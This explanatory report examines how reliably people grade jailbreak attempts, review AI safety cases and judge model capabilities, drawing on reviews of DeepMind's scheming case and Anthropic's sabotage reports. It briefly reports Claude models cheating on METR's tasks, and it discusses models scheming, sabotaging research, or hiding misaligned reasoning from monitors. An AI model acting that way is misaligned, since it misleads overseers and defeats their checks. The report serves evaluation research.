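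Wan and colleagues explain such cases by separating whether the model did what the request asked from whether the answer could cause harm. For example, a joke headline can satisfy a request for fake news without fooling anybody. Reasonable graders can weigh the two questions differently, so the company has to decide which one it wants answered before grading starts.

The cutoff can matter as much as the definition. When the researchers counted a score of 3 or more on the 1–5 scale as a success, the success rate was 4.6%. It fell to 1.3% when they counted only a score of 5, as some earlier researchers had done. A company could therefore cut its reported rate by more than two-thirds just by raising the cutoff. With the judge that used the 0–10 scale, the rate depended much less on the cutoff, staying between 5.6% and 6.2%, because that judge gave most answers a score near one end or the other.

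Other disagreements were plain mistakes. OpenAI Moderation assessed the answer without the request, and it sometimes flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs, though no sensible definition of a successful attack includes a refusal. Of the 34 Llama-3 answers that it flagged and the person did not, the phrase search identified 32 as refusals.

A grader may also be unable to check the answer. Wan and colleagues point out that an annotator with programming experience can judge whether code would work but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. Some of Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers asked the assistant how to build a bomb or make methamphetamine, and the researchers didn't know whether the people rating the replies could tell a working answer from a useless one. A clearer rubric can settle the definition and the cutoff, but it can't give graders the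 expertise to check such answers.

### Narrower questions

Graders have agreed far more often when their instructions left less to interpretation. In *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025), three expert annotators labelled 100 conversations in which someone had attacked a model over several turns. Under their rubric, they judged only whether the model's final answer faithfully completed the request, not how much harm it would do. All three gave the same label to 91 of the 100 conversations.

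That is equivalent to any two annotators agreeing 94% of the time on average. The corresponding kappa depends on how many attacks succeeded, which Zhang and colleagues don't report. It would be 0.88 if half did and 0.67 if 90% did, both higher than the 0.55 that Ganguli and colleagues found. The rubric may not explain the whole difference, because the annotators were experts and the two studies used different models and attacks. To isolate the rubric's effect, researchers would have to give the same graders the same transcripts with broad and narrow instructions, which neither team did.

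A narrow rubric also has drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that graders who look only at the last answer may undercount attacks that spread harmful content over several replies. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give a deliberately absurd example of a precise definition, under which an attack succeeds if the answer contains the word "hibiscus". Graders using this definition would agree almost perfectly, but their grades would not show how safe the model is.

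Experts with detailed scoring guidelines can still disagree when the question is broad. In *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 155 draft tests for AI agents and decided whether to accept, revise or exclude each one. They judged the quality of the tests, including whether they were realistic and whether the scoring would work, not whether attacks had succeeded. All three agreed on 93 tests, or 60%.

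That 60% is barely higher than chance would produce. The experts accepted 75.5%, 83.9% and 92.9% of the tests, so if each had accepted tests at random at those rates, all three would have accepted about 59% of the tests (0.755 × 0.839 × 0.929). The reviews were still useful, because the researchers rechecked the disputed tests and revised them where necessary.

To grade the attacks, Jin and colleagues looked for concrete traces, such as a secret password in a web page that the agent had built. They then gave an AI judge the records of what three agents had done, without the original verdicts. Its verdicts matched the originals in 93% to 94% of cases, a kappa of about 0.79 to 0.86. Both graders were software, but people would probably also find it easier to agree on whether a password is in a file than on whether an answer is harmful.

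### Do specialists agree?

Specialists can check more of an answer than crowdworkers, and in the studies so far they have agreed with each other more often. In *FUSE* (2026), which describes a method for testing dangerous abilities, three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 transcripts for how well the model defended itself and 50 answers for harm. They couldn't see which model had produced the text or how an AI judge had scored it. Their verdicts had a kappa of 0.71 on defence and 0.68 on harm.

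The graders agreed more closely on numerical scores than on verdicts. The intraclass correlation for the scores was 0.91 for defence and 0.85 for harm. This measure is near 1 when most of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the items and little comes from the graders. Some answers probably fell near the line between safe and unsafe, where a small difference in score leads to a different verdict.

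One of the three experts was consistently stricter than the others and never used the top of the scale for harm. If each expert graded a different model, a model could look safer or more dangerous because of who graded it. A company can check for this by giving all its graders some of the same transcripts.

The AI judge in the same study ranked answers in roughly the same order as the experts but gave much higher scores, by about 24 points on defence and 18 on harm. It overrated the models' defences most on the transcripts that the experts considered most serious, so an approver who saw only its scores would have been most misled about those transcripts.

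Human annotators for *BioDisclose* (2026), a set of biomedical safety tests, agreed even more closely, with a kappa of 0.93 on a four-level scale for how much restricted information an answer discloses. The scale gave them something specific to look for, though some answers were still hard to place. A grader without the right training could easily overrate a long, technical answer that contains nothing useful to an attacker, or miss the few details that matter in a short one.

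*SciHazard* (2026) compared experts with a committee of three AI models on a related task, rating how dangerous 360 scientific requests were. The rubric took into account how strictly international rules control the subject, and the committee chose the same level as the experts 91% of the time. But the grader of a red-team attempt has to judge the tested model's reply, and a request for a nerve agent is dangerous whatever the reply.

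These results don't apply directly to cybersecurity. A cyber specialist can often run code in an isolated environment to see what it does, whereas nobody can safely test a recipe for a chemical weapon. Running the code should remove some disagreements about whether an answer works, but the specialists would still have to decide how much working code adds to what an attacker could already find or write.

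Readers of a test report need to know who the graders were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks developers to disclose their graders' qualifications. Its sample report also describes removing five questions because two experts disagreed about them. Removing disputed items from red-team results would be a mistake, though it makes sense for an exam, where a disputed question may be a bad one. If Wan and colleagues had removed the 112 responses that their automated graders disagreed about, they would have lost most of the attacks that the person considered successful. Only 10 successes would have remained among 928 responses, and the success rate would have fallen from the person's 4.6% to about 1.1%.

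### Can anyone compare two success rates?

A company may want to claim that its new model is safer than the old one, or than a competitor's, because fewer attacks succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such claims often lack support. They compare attack success rates to survival rates in medicine. If 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the old one, but doctors followed the first group for two years and the second for three, the comparison means little, however many patients took part.

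The researchers say a comparison of success rates is sound if it meets two conditions. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, which they call *conceptual coherence*, and each estimate must be accurate, which they call *measurement validity*.

Conceptual coherence depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests the testers use, the conditions under which they attack, and how they combine repeated attempts. If each attempt on the imaginary chatbot has a 1.5% chance of working and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 50 of them has a 1 − 0.985⁵⁰ ≈ 53% chance of at least one success. Two companies with equally safe systems could therefore accurately report 1.5% and 53%, if one measured success per attempt and the other measured it over 50 attempts.

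Measurement validity depends largely on the grader. If α is the true success rate, h is the grader's hit rate and f is the grader's false alarm rate, then on average

measured rate = h × α + f × (1 − α)

If the person's labels are correct, Llama Guard 3 caught 45 of 48 successful attacks (about 94%) and wrongly counted 20 of 992 failed attacks as successes (about 2%). With those error rates, a system on which 1.5% of attacks truly succeed would get a measured success rate of about 3.4%, and more than half of the counted successes would be false alarms. That share grows as systems get safer, and a system that no attack could beat would still have a measured rate of about 2%.

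The best reply is that comparisons can survive imperfect grading. If the same grader judges two systems on the same requests, and makes errors at the same rates on both, the formula gives

difference in measured rates = (h − f) × difference in true rates

The measured gap is then smaller than the true one, but it still shows which attack works more often, as long as the grader is better than guessing. A large gap also remains visible despite many grading errors. According to all eight graders that Wan and colleagues tested, one attack worked far more often than the other, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points.

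This reply works for large differences within one study but is much weaker for small ones, because graders don't always make errors at the same rate on different models. HarmBench's classifier missed 5 of the 22 successful attacks the person found on Llama-2 but 16 of the 26 on Llama-3, mostly because it didn't count answers to requests for misinformation as successes. That made Llama-3 look safer than Llama-2, although the person had found slightly more successful attacks on it. When studies use different requests, definitions and graders, an approver can learn very little from even the direction of a small difference between their results.

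Wan and colleagues recommend checking the grader against a small sample labelled by people, and using more than one grader to compare models. For the imaginary chatbot, the company could have two chemists independently reread all 6 counted successes and a random sample of the 394 counted failures. The failures need checking because they include the 12 useful answers that the first graders missed.

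## How well do reviewers find faults in a safety case?

No published experiment appears to have measured the share of faults that reviewers find in an AI safety case. The evidence comes instead from outside reviewers' detailed published criticism of a few real cases, and from psychology experiments on how well people judge much simpler arguments. The published criticism shows what faults people can find, but not what they overlook.

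### Older industries have little evidence either

Safety cases go back to the nuclear industry of the 1950s, and in Britain new defence, nuclear and rail systems need one before they can enter service. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, looked for evidence about how well safety cases work and found very little. The main study relied on earlier publications and on interviews in which people described their own practice. Other papers report on big projects that used safety cases and went well, but Habli and colleagues consider these little more than anecdotes.

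Good evidence is hard to get because companies rarely publish their safety cases, and no manager will pay to develop the same system twice, with and without a safety case. Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety activities lack this kind of evidence too, and they don't conclude that safety cases fail. All three authors work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the method, so they have little reason to understate the evidence for it.

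They also suggest that safety cases may help mainly by making engineers think harder about their own system. If so, writing a case could be worthwhile even if reviewers were poor at spotting its faults, though an approver still couldn't rely on the review to find them.

### Six people review Google DeepMind's case

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review of that safety case by six outsiders.

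The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Between them they knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, although some had never worked on a safety case. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. Then they divided up checking the logic, weighing the evidence and working out how the model might cause harm. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and was able to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers relied on public documents.

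DeepMind's argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what it is and the setting it is in.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both steps are true, the conclusion follows. DeepMind supported step 1 with published work and a comparison with human employees, and step 2 with tests of the model. The reviewers praised the case for being unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses, but they found faults in nearly every part.

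| Part of the case | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Purpose | They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to approve the model or had published it only as research. |
| Main claim | It covered any severe harm from a misaligned model, while the text mostly discussed harm from scheming. DeepMind did not define "severe harm". |
| System | DeepMind did not specify whether the claim covered only the model or also its tools, memory and guardrails. |
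| Deployment | "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. |
| Need for stealth | The support was a short comparison with human employees, without worked examples or formal analysis. |
| Tests | They gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked these abilities in real use. |
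| Expiry | DeepMind expected the case to hold for immediate successors within four months, but did not tie this to anything measurable. |
| Remaining doubts | DeepMind listed several defeaters itself without estimating the risk they left or explaining why it was acceptable. |

Most of these faults are omissions. Reviewers who checked the case sentence by sentence for errors could have missed them, because they would need to know what a complete safety case contains to notice a missing part.

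### Can ordinary oversight prevent severe harm?

The reviewers challenged step 1 most directly. DeepMind claimed that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers looked for people who had caused great harm without hiding anything, and found two examples.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put UK losses alone at $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, people with access to an important system caused the damage without any stealth when the ordinary controls failed.

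CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital. The reviewers' own threshold for severe harm was $1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital's loss was less than half the dollar figure.

Both were accidents, whereas DeepMind's claim is about sabotage. This difference is a weak defence of the claim, because controls that let through a harmful change made by mistake could also let through the same change made on purpose. A better defence is that DeepMind's other work describes severe harm as harm to humanity on a significant scale, and an expensive computer outage may not qualify. But the safety case did not define the term, so nobody can settle whether CrowdStrike refutes the claim.

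### Experience and early fault-finding

The team members' first notes, once pooled, already included many of the faults that the team later analysed in detail. Barrett and colleagues report that members with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety assurance identified problems more quickly.

This observation comes from six people, and Barrett and colleagues don't report a correlation. With a group that small, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Experienced members may also have been more willing to write down a doubt. The finding justifies a proper test of whether experience predicts fault-finding, but it is too weak a basis for a company to choose its reviewers.

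### How many faults did the team miss?

The review can't show how well reviewers find faults, because nobody has a complete list of the faults in DeepMind's safety case. But when the team reread its first notes at the end of the project, it found four significant points that it had never followed up. One was that DeepMind had examined whether the model was able to scheme but not whether it was inclined to. Another was that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.

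Because the members first read the case separately, a team like this could estimate how much it had missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faults, another finds 10, and 6 faults are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's faults, so their hit rate is probably about 50%, and their 10 faults are probably about half of the total:

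estimated total = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together the two reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so they probably missed about four. This estimate will usually be too low, because it assumes that every fault is equally easy to find and that one reviewer finding a fault doesn't change the other's chance of finding it. If a fault can't be seen from outside the company, two outside reviewers will both miss it and the formula won't count it.

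The false alarm rate is also unknown, because no independent group has checked which of the reviewers' objections stand. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, which probably helped them find more faults but may also have lowered their threshold for calling something a fault. They also held the case to the standard for a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant the case only as research, some of the omissions matter much less.

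### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

METR has reviewed similar documents with much more help from the developer. Anthropic's sabotage risk reports consider whether a Claude model might act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by spoiling safety research or hiding a weakness in code. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Opus 4 and 4.1, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Opus 4.6. Both times, Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and METR agreed with the conclusion but disputed parts of the argument.

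| | Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February to March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What METR accepted | The models were unreliable at highly complex tasks. | Anthropic's tests had found no evidence of dangerous, consistent misaligned goals. |
| What METR disputed | Whether misaligned reasoning would show up in what the model wrote, and how far its awareness of being tested had affected the results | Whether the tests would have caught a model that was hiding such goals, and whether Anthropic had shown an upper limit on the model's abilities |
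| Access | Unredacted report, an internal review, sample data, written and spoken answers, and an interview with one volunteer employee | Unredacted report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions |
| Anthropic's control over publication | It checked METR's text before publication and made no changes. | It could veto publication. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less. |

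This access exposed an error that no reader of the public report could have found. Claude models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic can monitor that reasoning for signs of bad intentions. But if training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still having them. METR asked whether training had put any such pressure on the reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

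In 2026 Anthropic privately told METR about problems with an experiment on Opus 4.6. The experiment tested how well the model could carry out suspicious tasks without attracting attention. The model's true score was probably lower than the published one. The news made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

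METR also had evidence from its own tests of how long a task each model could complete. It had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and the earlier Opus 4.5 in five, although the two sets of tests were not strictly comparable. Anthropic's assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR thought the assessment could have missed other misbehaviour, perhaps worse. METR also objected that Anthropic's main evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees.

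Anthropic fixed many of the faults METR raised. In 2025 an earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3. In 2026 Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft, and METR then dropped 6 minor and 2 significant issues. METR kept both of its major objections and was still "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals. A shorter list of issues doesn't necessarily mean a safer model, because a company can fix some issues by editing its report. Two of the minor issues METR dropped, for example, were about sentences whose reasoning Anthropic hadn't explained.

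In its response to the 2025 reviews by METR and an internal team, Anthropic largely agreed with the criticism but did not endorse every concern. This suggests that most of METR's objections were not false alarms, but it is not evidence about any faults METR missed.

METR's agreement on Opus 4.6 also depended partly on events outside the report. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The review therefore came too late to inform the release. A few weeks without a major incident are also weak evidence against a kind of sabotage whose effects might appear much later.

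The company's veto is a further reason for caution, because readers can't tell whether the published reviews are typical. METR reported no attempt by Anthropic to suppress criticism, but it wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive information. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve the industry-wide report, although METR cautions that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

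### Does a safety case encourage confirmation bias?

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases can do harm, apart from their cost. One of her concerns is confirmation bias. An author whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and the reviewer then starts from the evidence that the author chose. She proposes trying to show that the system is unsafe instead.

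Habli and colleagues reply to some criticisms of safety cases but not to this one. They reject the complaint that engineers write a safety case only at the end of a project, when it is too late to change much. Advocates of safety cases have long wanted engineers to develop the case alongside the system. Habli and colleagues do accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

Other advocates have adopted Leveson's remedy. Robin Bloomfield, who helped to establish the modern safety case in the 1990s, is one of Barrett's co-authors. In their review of DeepMind's case, they try to prove the system unsafe and cite Leveson for this approach. Both sides therefore want somebody to attack the argument, but they can still disagree about whether an attacker who has read the case can think of dangers its author left out. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers assess the risks themselves before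 they read the developer's assessment.

An experiment could test Leveson's concern directly. Half the reviewers would receive a complete safety case and the other half only its main claim and the raw evidence, with the same faults planted in both versions. If the reviewers with the complete case missed more of the faults, that would suggest the argument itself makes faults harder to find.

### Fallacies in published cases

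A safety case can mislead people even if every fact in it is correct. In 2006, Greenwell and colleagues catalogued fallacies in published safety cases, which are steps in an argument that look reasonable but don't support the conclusion. The imaginary chatbot's safety case would contain a fallacy if its writer argued that the public can't get weapon instructions in any language because attacks in English rarely worked.

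DeepMind's comparison between AI systems and employees is an example of a weak analogy. Barrett and colleagues point out that AI systems can work faster and on a larger scale than people, that many copies can fail in the same way at once, and that they may produce more work than anyone can check. Oversight that is enough for employees may therefore not be enough for AI. DeepMind also cited two papers as "expert consensus" that a model needs basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. The reviewers read the papers and found that they supported the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

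*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts defeaters, or doubts raised about real safety arguments, into seven broad categories. The researchers searched publications from 2004 to 2024 and added their own team's arguments about small drones, but ended up with only six arguments from ten papers. They often found papers that presented part of a safety case without mentioning any defeaters. Such catalogues can help reviewers know what to look for, but they can't show what share of faults reviewers find, because they contain only the faults that somebody noticed.

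### Prior beliefs

People also find an argument more convincing when they already agree with its conclusion. *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, by Deans-Browne and Singmann, compared the effect of people's beliefs with that of the argument's quality. Hedrih (2025) describes their three experiments in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*.

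Participants recruited online rated arguments about disputed political claims, such as whether abortion should be legal in the US. Some arguments were good, with strong statistical or causal evidence, and others had flaws such as circular reasoning or an appeal to authority. Participants rated the good arguments higher, but whether they agreed with the claim affected their ratings about three times as much as the quality of the argument did. This held whether they stated their beliefs before or after rating the arguments.

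The third experiment included arguments whose evidence contradicted itself. The researchers made a left-wing and a right-wing version of each by reordering essentially the same sentences. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each preferred the versions that matched their politics.

The factor of three shouldn't be applied to safety reviewers, because it depends on how bad the bad arguments were and how strongly people felt about the topics. The participants also were not experts with weeks to study each argument. FORRT, which tracks replications, lists one successful replication, but Deans-Browne led that study too.

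Reviewers' prior beliefs could bias an AI safety review in either direction. An employee who believes that the company's models are safe may accept a poor argument for releasing one, while an outsider who believes that they are dangerous may reject a good argument. A company that replaces the employee with the outsider will probably catch more faults but may also get more false alarms.

### Who wrote it?

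How critically reviewers read an argument may also depend on who they think wrote it. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 American adults to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy. Four groups were told that the comments were written by a human, by an AI, by a human with help from an AI, or by an AI with help from a human. A fifth group was told nothing about the author. In fact, people had written all the comments with help from AI.

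Participants rated sound comments about the same whatever the label, at an average of 3.84 out of 5. The label mattered for the fallacious ones:

| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

With no label, participants rated sound comments about 1.4 points higher than fallacious ones. When they thought a human was the author, the gap shrank to about 0.5, so they were much worse at telling good reasoning from bad. They were about equally confident either way, which suggests they didn't notice the effect. Those who thought a human was the main author also finished about three minutes sooner, perhaps because they read less critically.

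The participants were members of the public who had a brief introduction to fallacies, and a news comment is far simpler than a safety case. The experiment also compared humans with AI, so it did not test whether people judge respected safety teams differently from unknown ones. The result still matters for companies whose staff write safety cases with AI help, because "human with AI assistance" was one of the two labels that made people most lenient.

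### The nearest measured detection rates

Two 1998 studies, one by Godlee and colleagues and one by Baxt and colleagues, tested whether journal reviewers could find planted errors. The sabotage study by Shenoy and colleagues is closer to safety case review because its auditors examined AI safety research. They fully identified the planted flaw only 17% of the time.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, because they often found different errors. The seven errors that no system found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

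People may not have the same weakness, and Litvak did not measure false alarms. But the result matters for designing a safety-case test, because most of the faults in DeepMind's case were omissions. If a tester planted only false statements, reviewers could score well and still often miss omissions.

None of these detection rates can be used as an estimate of how often safety-case reviewers find faults. The auditors in the sabotage study had 90 minutes, whereas the DeepMind team had about four person-months and METR could question the developer, which should help safety-case reviewers find more. But research papers usually have a familiar format, so reviewers know roughly what they should contain, while AI companies have no agreed format for a safety case. Some faults also aren't in the document. Nobody could have discovered the training pressure on Claude's reasoning just by reading Anthropic's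 report more carefully.

*Tampered ML* (2026) describes a way to check that a planted fault is fair, which could be used in a test on safety cases. Researchers altered the designs of published machine-learning experiments, then showed human reviewers the original and altered versions side by side. The reviewers chose the sounder design before they learned what the flaw was, then judged whether the flaw was real and consequential.

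*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a related measure for companies' everyday work, the share of planted flaws (such as a hidden weakness in code) that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers.

Testers could plant realistic faults modelled on those found in reviews of DeepMind's and Anthropic's documents. For example, they could delete a case's definition of severe harm, or extend a claim about one team's use of a model to the whole company. They could also let reviewers question the developer, have the developer give one wrong answer like the one Anthropic first gave METR, and count how many reviewers ask for the evidence behind it.

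## Do approvers know the limits of their own judgement?

Experts who judge AI systems often know they are unsure, but a company can overlook that doubt when it combines many opinions into one conclusion. A well-documented example is a survey that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

### Sixteen employees and one threshold

Anthropic's rules at the time included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to identify the most serious risks from the model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level.

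Anthropic had built automated tests to show that a model fell short of the threshold, but Opus 4.6 did too well on most of them. In one test, with experimental software around it, the model made a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic had treated a 300-fold improvement as equivalent to 40 hours of an expert's work. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The survey was mainly meant to inform the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final decision with the chief executive.

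The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and *scaffolding* (software that helps a model work through long tasks).

| | Already possible | Likely within three months | Unlikely (under 50%) | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 2 | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| After Anthropic contacted the first five | 0 | 0 | 15 | 1 |

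Anthropic contacted the five because several of them had given inconsistent answers, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. The company reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It summarised the result as 0 out of 16.

That summary was wrong about one person. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this employee "was clearly answering something different". Even if that is true, the employee did not answer no to this question. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

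In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic described the model as being in a "gray zone". It called its case for ruling out the threshold more tenuous than for any earlier model, and expected models in the near future to cross it. It also prepared the sabotage risk report that its rules would have required if Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. This is a sensible way to act on an uncertain judgement, because the report is useful even if the judgement is wrong.

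Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, sounded much surer. It described Opus 4.6 as "far from" being able to fully automate the activities needed for research in key fields, and rated the risk as "very low". The two documents don't strictly contradict each other, since replacing every researcher is much harder than replacing a junior one. But the survey about junior researchers was also the main evidence for the claim about full automation, and the summary that a busy reader would see leaves out the doubts that came with the survey.

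### METR's objections to the survey

METR's most damaging objection is that the lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 15 employees would have ticked that option whether they privately put the chance at 1% or 40%.

Suppose wrongly ruling out that the model has crossed the threshold is four times as bad as wrongly declaring that it has. The approver should then take the extra precautions whenever the probability is above 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%, but can't tell from the survey whether the staff's estimates were above or below that. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any percentage. With percentages, Anthropic could also have scored the forecasts after the three months ended in May, although somebody would first have had to judge whether the improved model was good enough to replace a researcher.

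The wording also favoured "no". Staff were told in the title that the survey was about ASL-4, the safety level linked to the threshold, and in the opening line that their answers would be one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it reasonable to mention the purpose but suspected that the framing nudged people towards answers that made the model look less capable.

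Anthropic then followed up only with the employees who had given worrying answers. If a few employees had misread the question, this would have caught those who said yes because they imagined too easy a threshold, but missed those who said no because they imagined too hard a threshold. The remaining mistakes would all make the model look safer. Asking all 16 employees the same clarifying questions would have been fairer. METR found no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five it followed up with, though METR saw only summaries of the conversations.

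METR rated the follow-ups, the wording and the small sample as minor issues. Five of the 16 people surveyed first disagreed with "unlikely". If the 16 had been a random sample of staff, that would suggest 31% of employees disagreed (95% interval 11% to 59%). If the final count of 0 out of 15 is right, up to 18% could still disagree. A larger survey would narrow both ranges, but Anthropic would still have to decide how to count people who change their minds.

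Choosing whom to ask is difficult too. Earlier surveys focused on the employees who used Claude most, but Anthropic included others this time because it thought heavy users' work might be unusually easy to automate. However, people who have used a model less know less about what it can do, and METR especially doubted that they could estimate what the model would achieve with the best possible tools.

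Even if staff had answered with perfect accuracy, the question they were asked was too narrow. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously without completely replacing anyone. For example, AI might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the overall direction. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for automation in other fields, such as weapons development. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

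METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. As in its review of the sabotage report, it relied partly on evidence from after the release, including its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. Anthropic's conclusion was probably correct, but the survey did not justify so much confidence in it.

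### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR had another reason to distrust the answers, which would apply however many employees Anthropic asked. In 2025 it ran a randomised trial comparing experienced open-source developers' work with and without the AI tools of the time. The developers believed AI made them faster, but it made them slower.

The developers were judging their own work, in a field they knew well. But a developer who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without AI, so they can't check their impression of how much it helped. Anthropic's staff have the same problem when they estimate how much Claude helps them. In the Opus 4.6 survey, their estimates of their own productivity gains ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Claude probably does help some of them more than others, because they do different jobs, but nobody can tell how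 much of the spread this explains.

The trial is weaker evidence about the survey's main question, because the developers estimated their own speed, while Anthropic's staff had to predict whether a model could replace a colleague. The developers overrated AI, and if Anthropic's staff did the same, the model was even further from replacing a researcher than they thought. The trial gives reason to doubt the staff's accuracy, but it is not evidence that they underestimated the danger.

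The study also tested tools from early 2025, and newer ones may well save developers time. That would not make their estimates reliable, because developers still couldn't compare the same task with and without AI.

The problem became more important with Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive on average as they would be without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined what this number meant. On one straightforward reading, AI helps Anthropic as much as it would help to have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. According to the post, this would be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner if it were true.

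Anthropic took the estimate seriously but did not treat it as a measure of the speed of its research. Research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale, and the company calculated that overall progress had less than doubled. It has been similarly cautious about a count of merged code, which put a typical engineer's daily output in the second quarter of 2026 at eight times the 2024 level. The State of AI quotes Anthropic as calling that "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

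The company also checked several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Each contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. The checks show how a company can correct its staff's first impressions. But as Anthropic acknowledged, it had concentrated on claims of success, so it could have missed contributions that people had underrated. The survey follow-ups for Opus 4.6 had the same weakness.

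### What changed in Anthropic's later assessments

Anthropic surveyed staff again for Mythos Preview and fixed one of the faults METR had found. It asked 18 people and published their first answers without following up on any. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, and four gave the model a 50% chance of becoming one within three months.

Anthropic said it suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as happened the previous time. It may be right, but that time it questioned only the people who had given worrying answers, so the earlier fall is weak evidence for discounting the new numbers.

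Before any follow-up, 5 of 16 employees gave a worrying answer about Opus 4.6, and 5 of 18 did so about Mythos Preview, a clearly more capable model. With so few people, the true share could have risen a lot without showing up in the survey. The staff may also have come to expect more of a junior researcher as they watched each model fail in new ways. Either way, an approver couldn't use this survey to track how close each new model was to the threshold.

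Anthropic described the results as consistent with Mythos Preview not being a replacement for an entry-level researcher. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Mythos the System Card*, objected that this was the wrong test, because an approver who wants to rule out a possibility needs results that would be surprising if it were true. Anthropic had partly answered this in February, when it wrote that a model over the threshold should receive many positive answers from staff in most or all parts of the company. Five out of 18 is not obviously "many", but the company had not set a number in advance, so it could decide what counted as many after seeing the answers.

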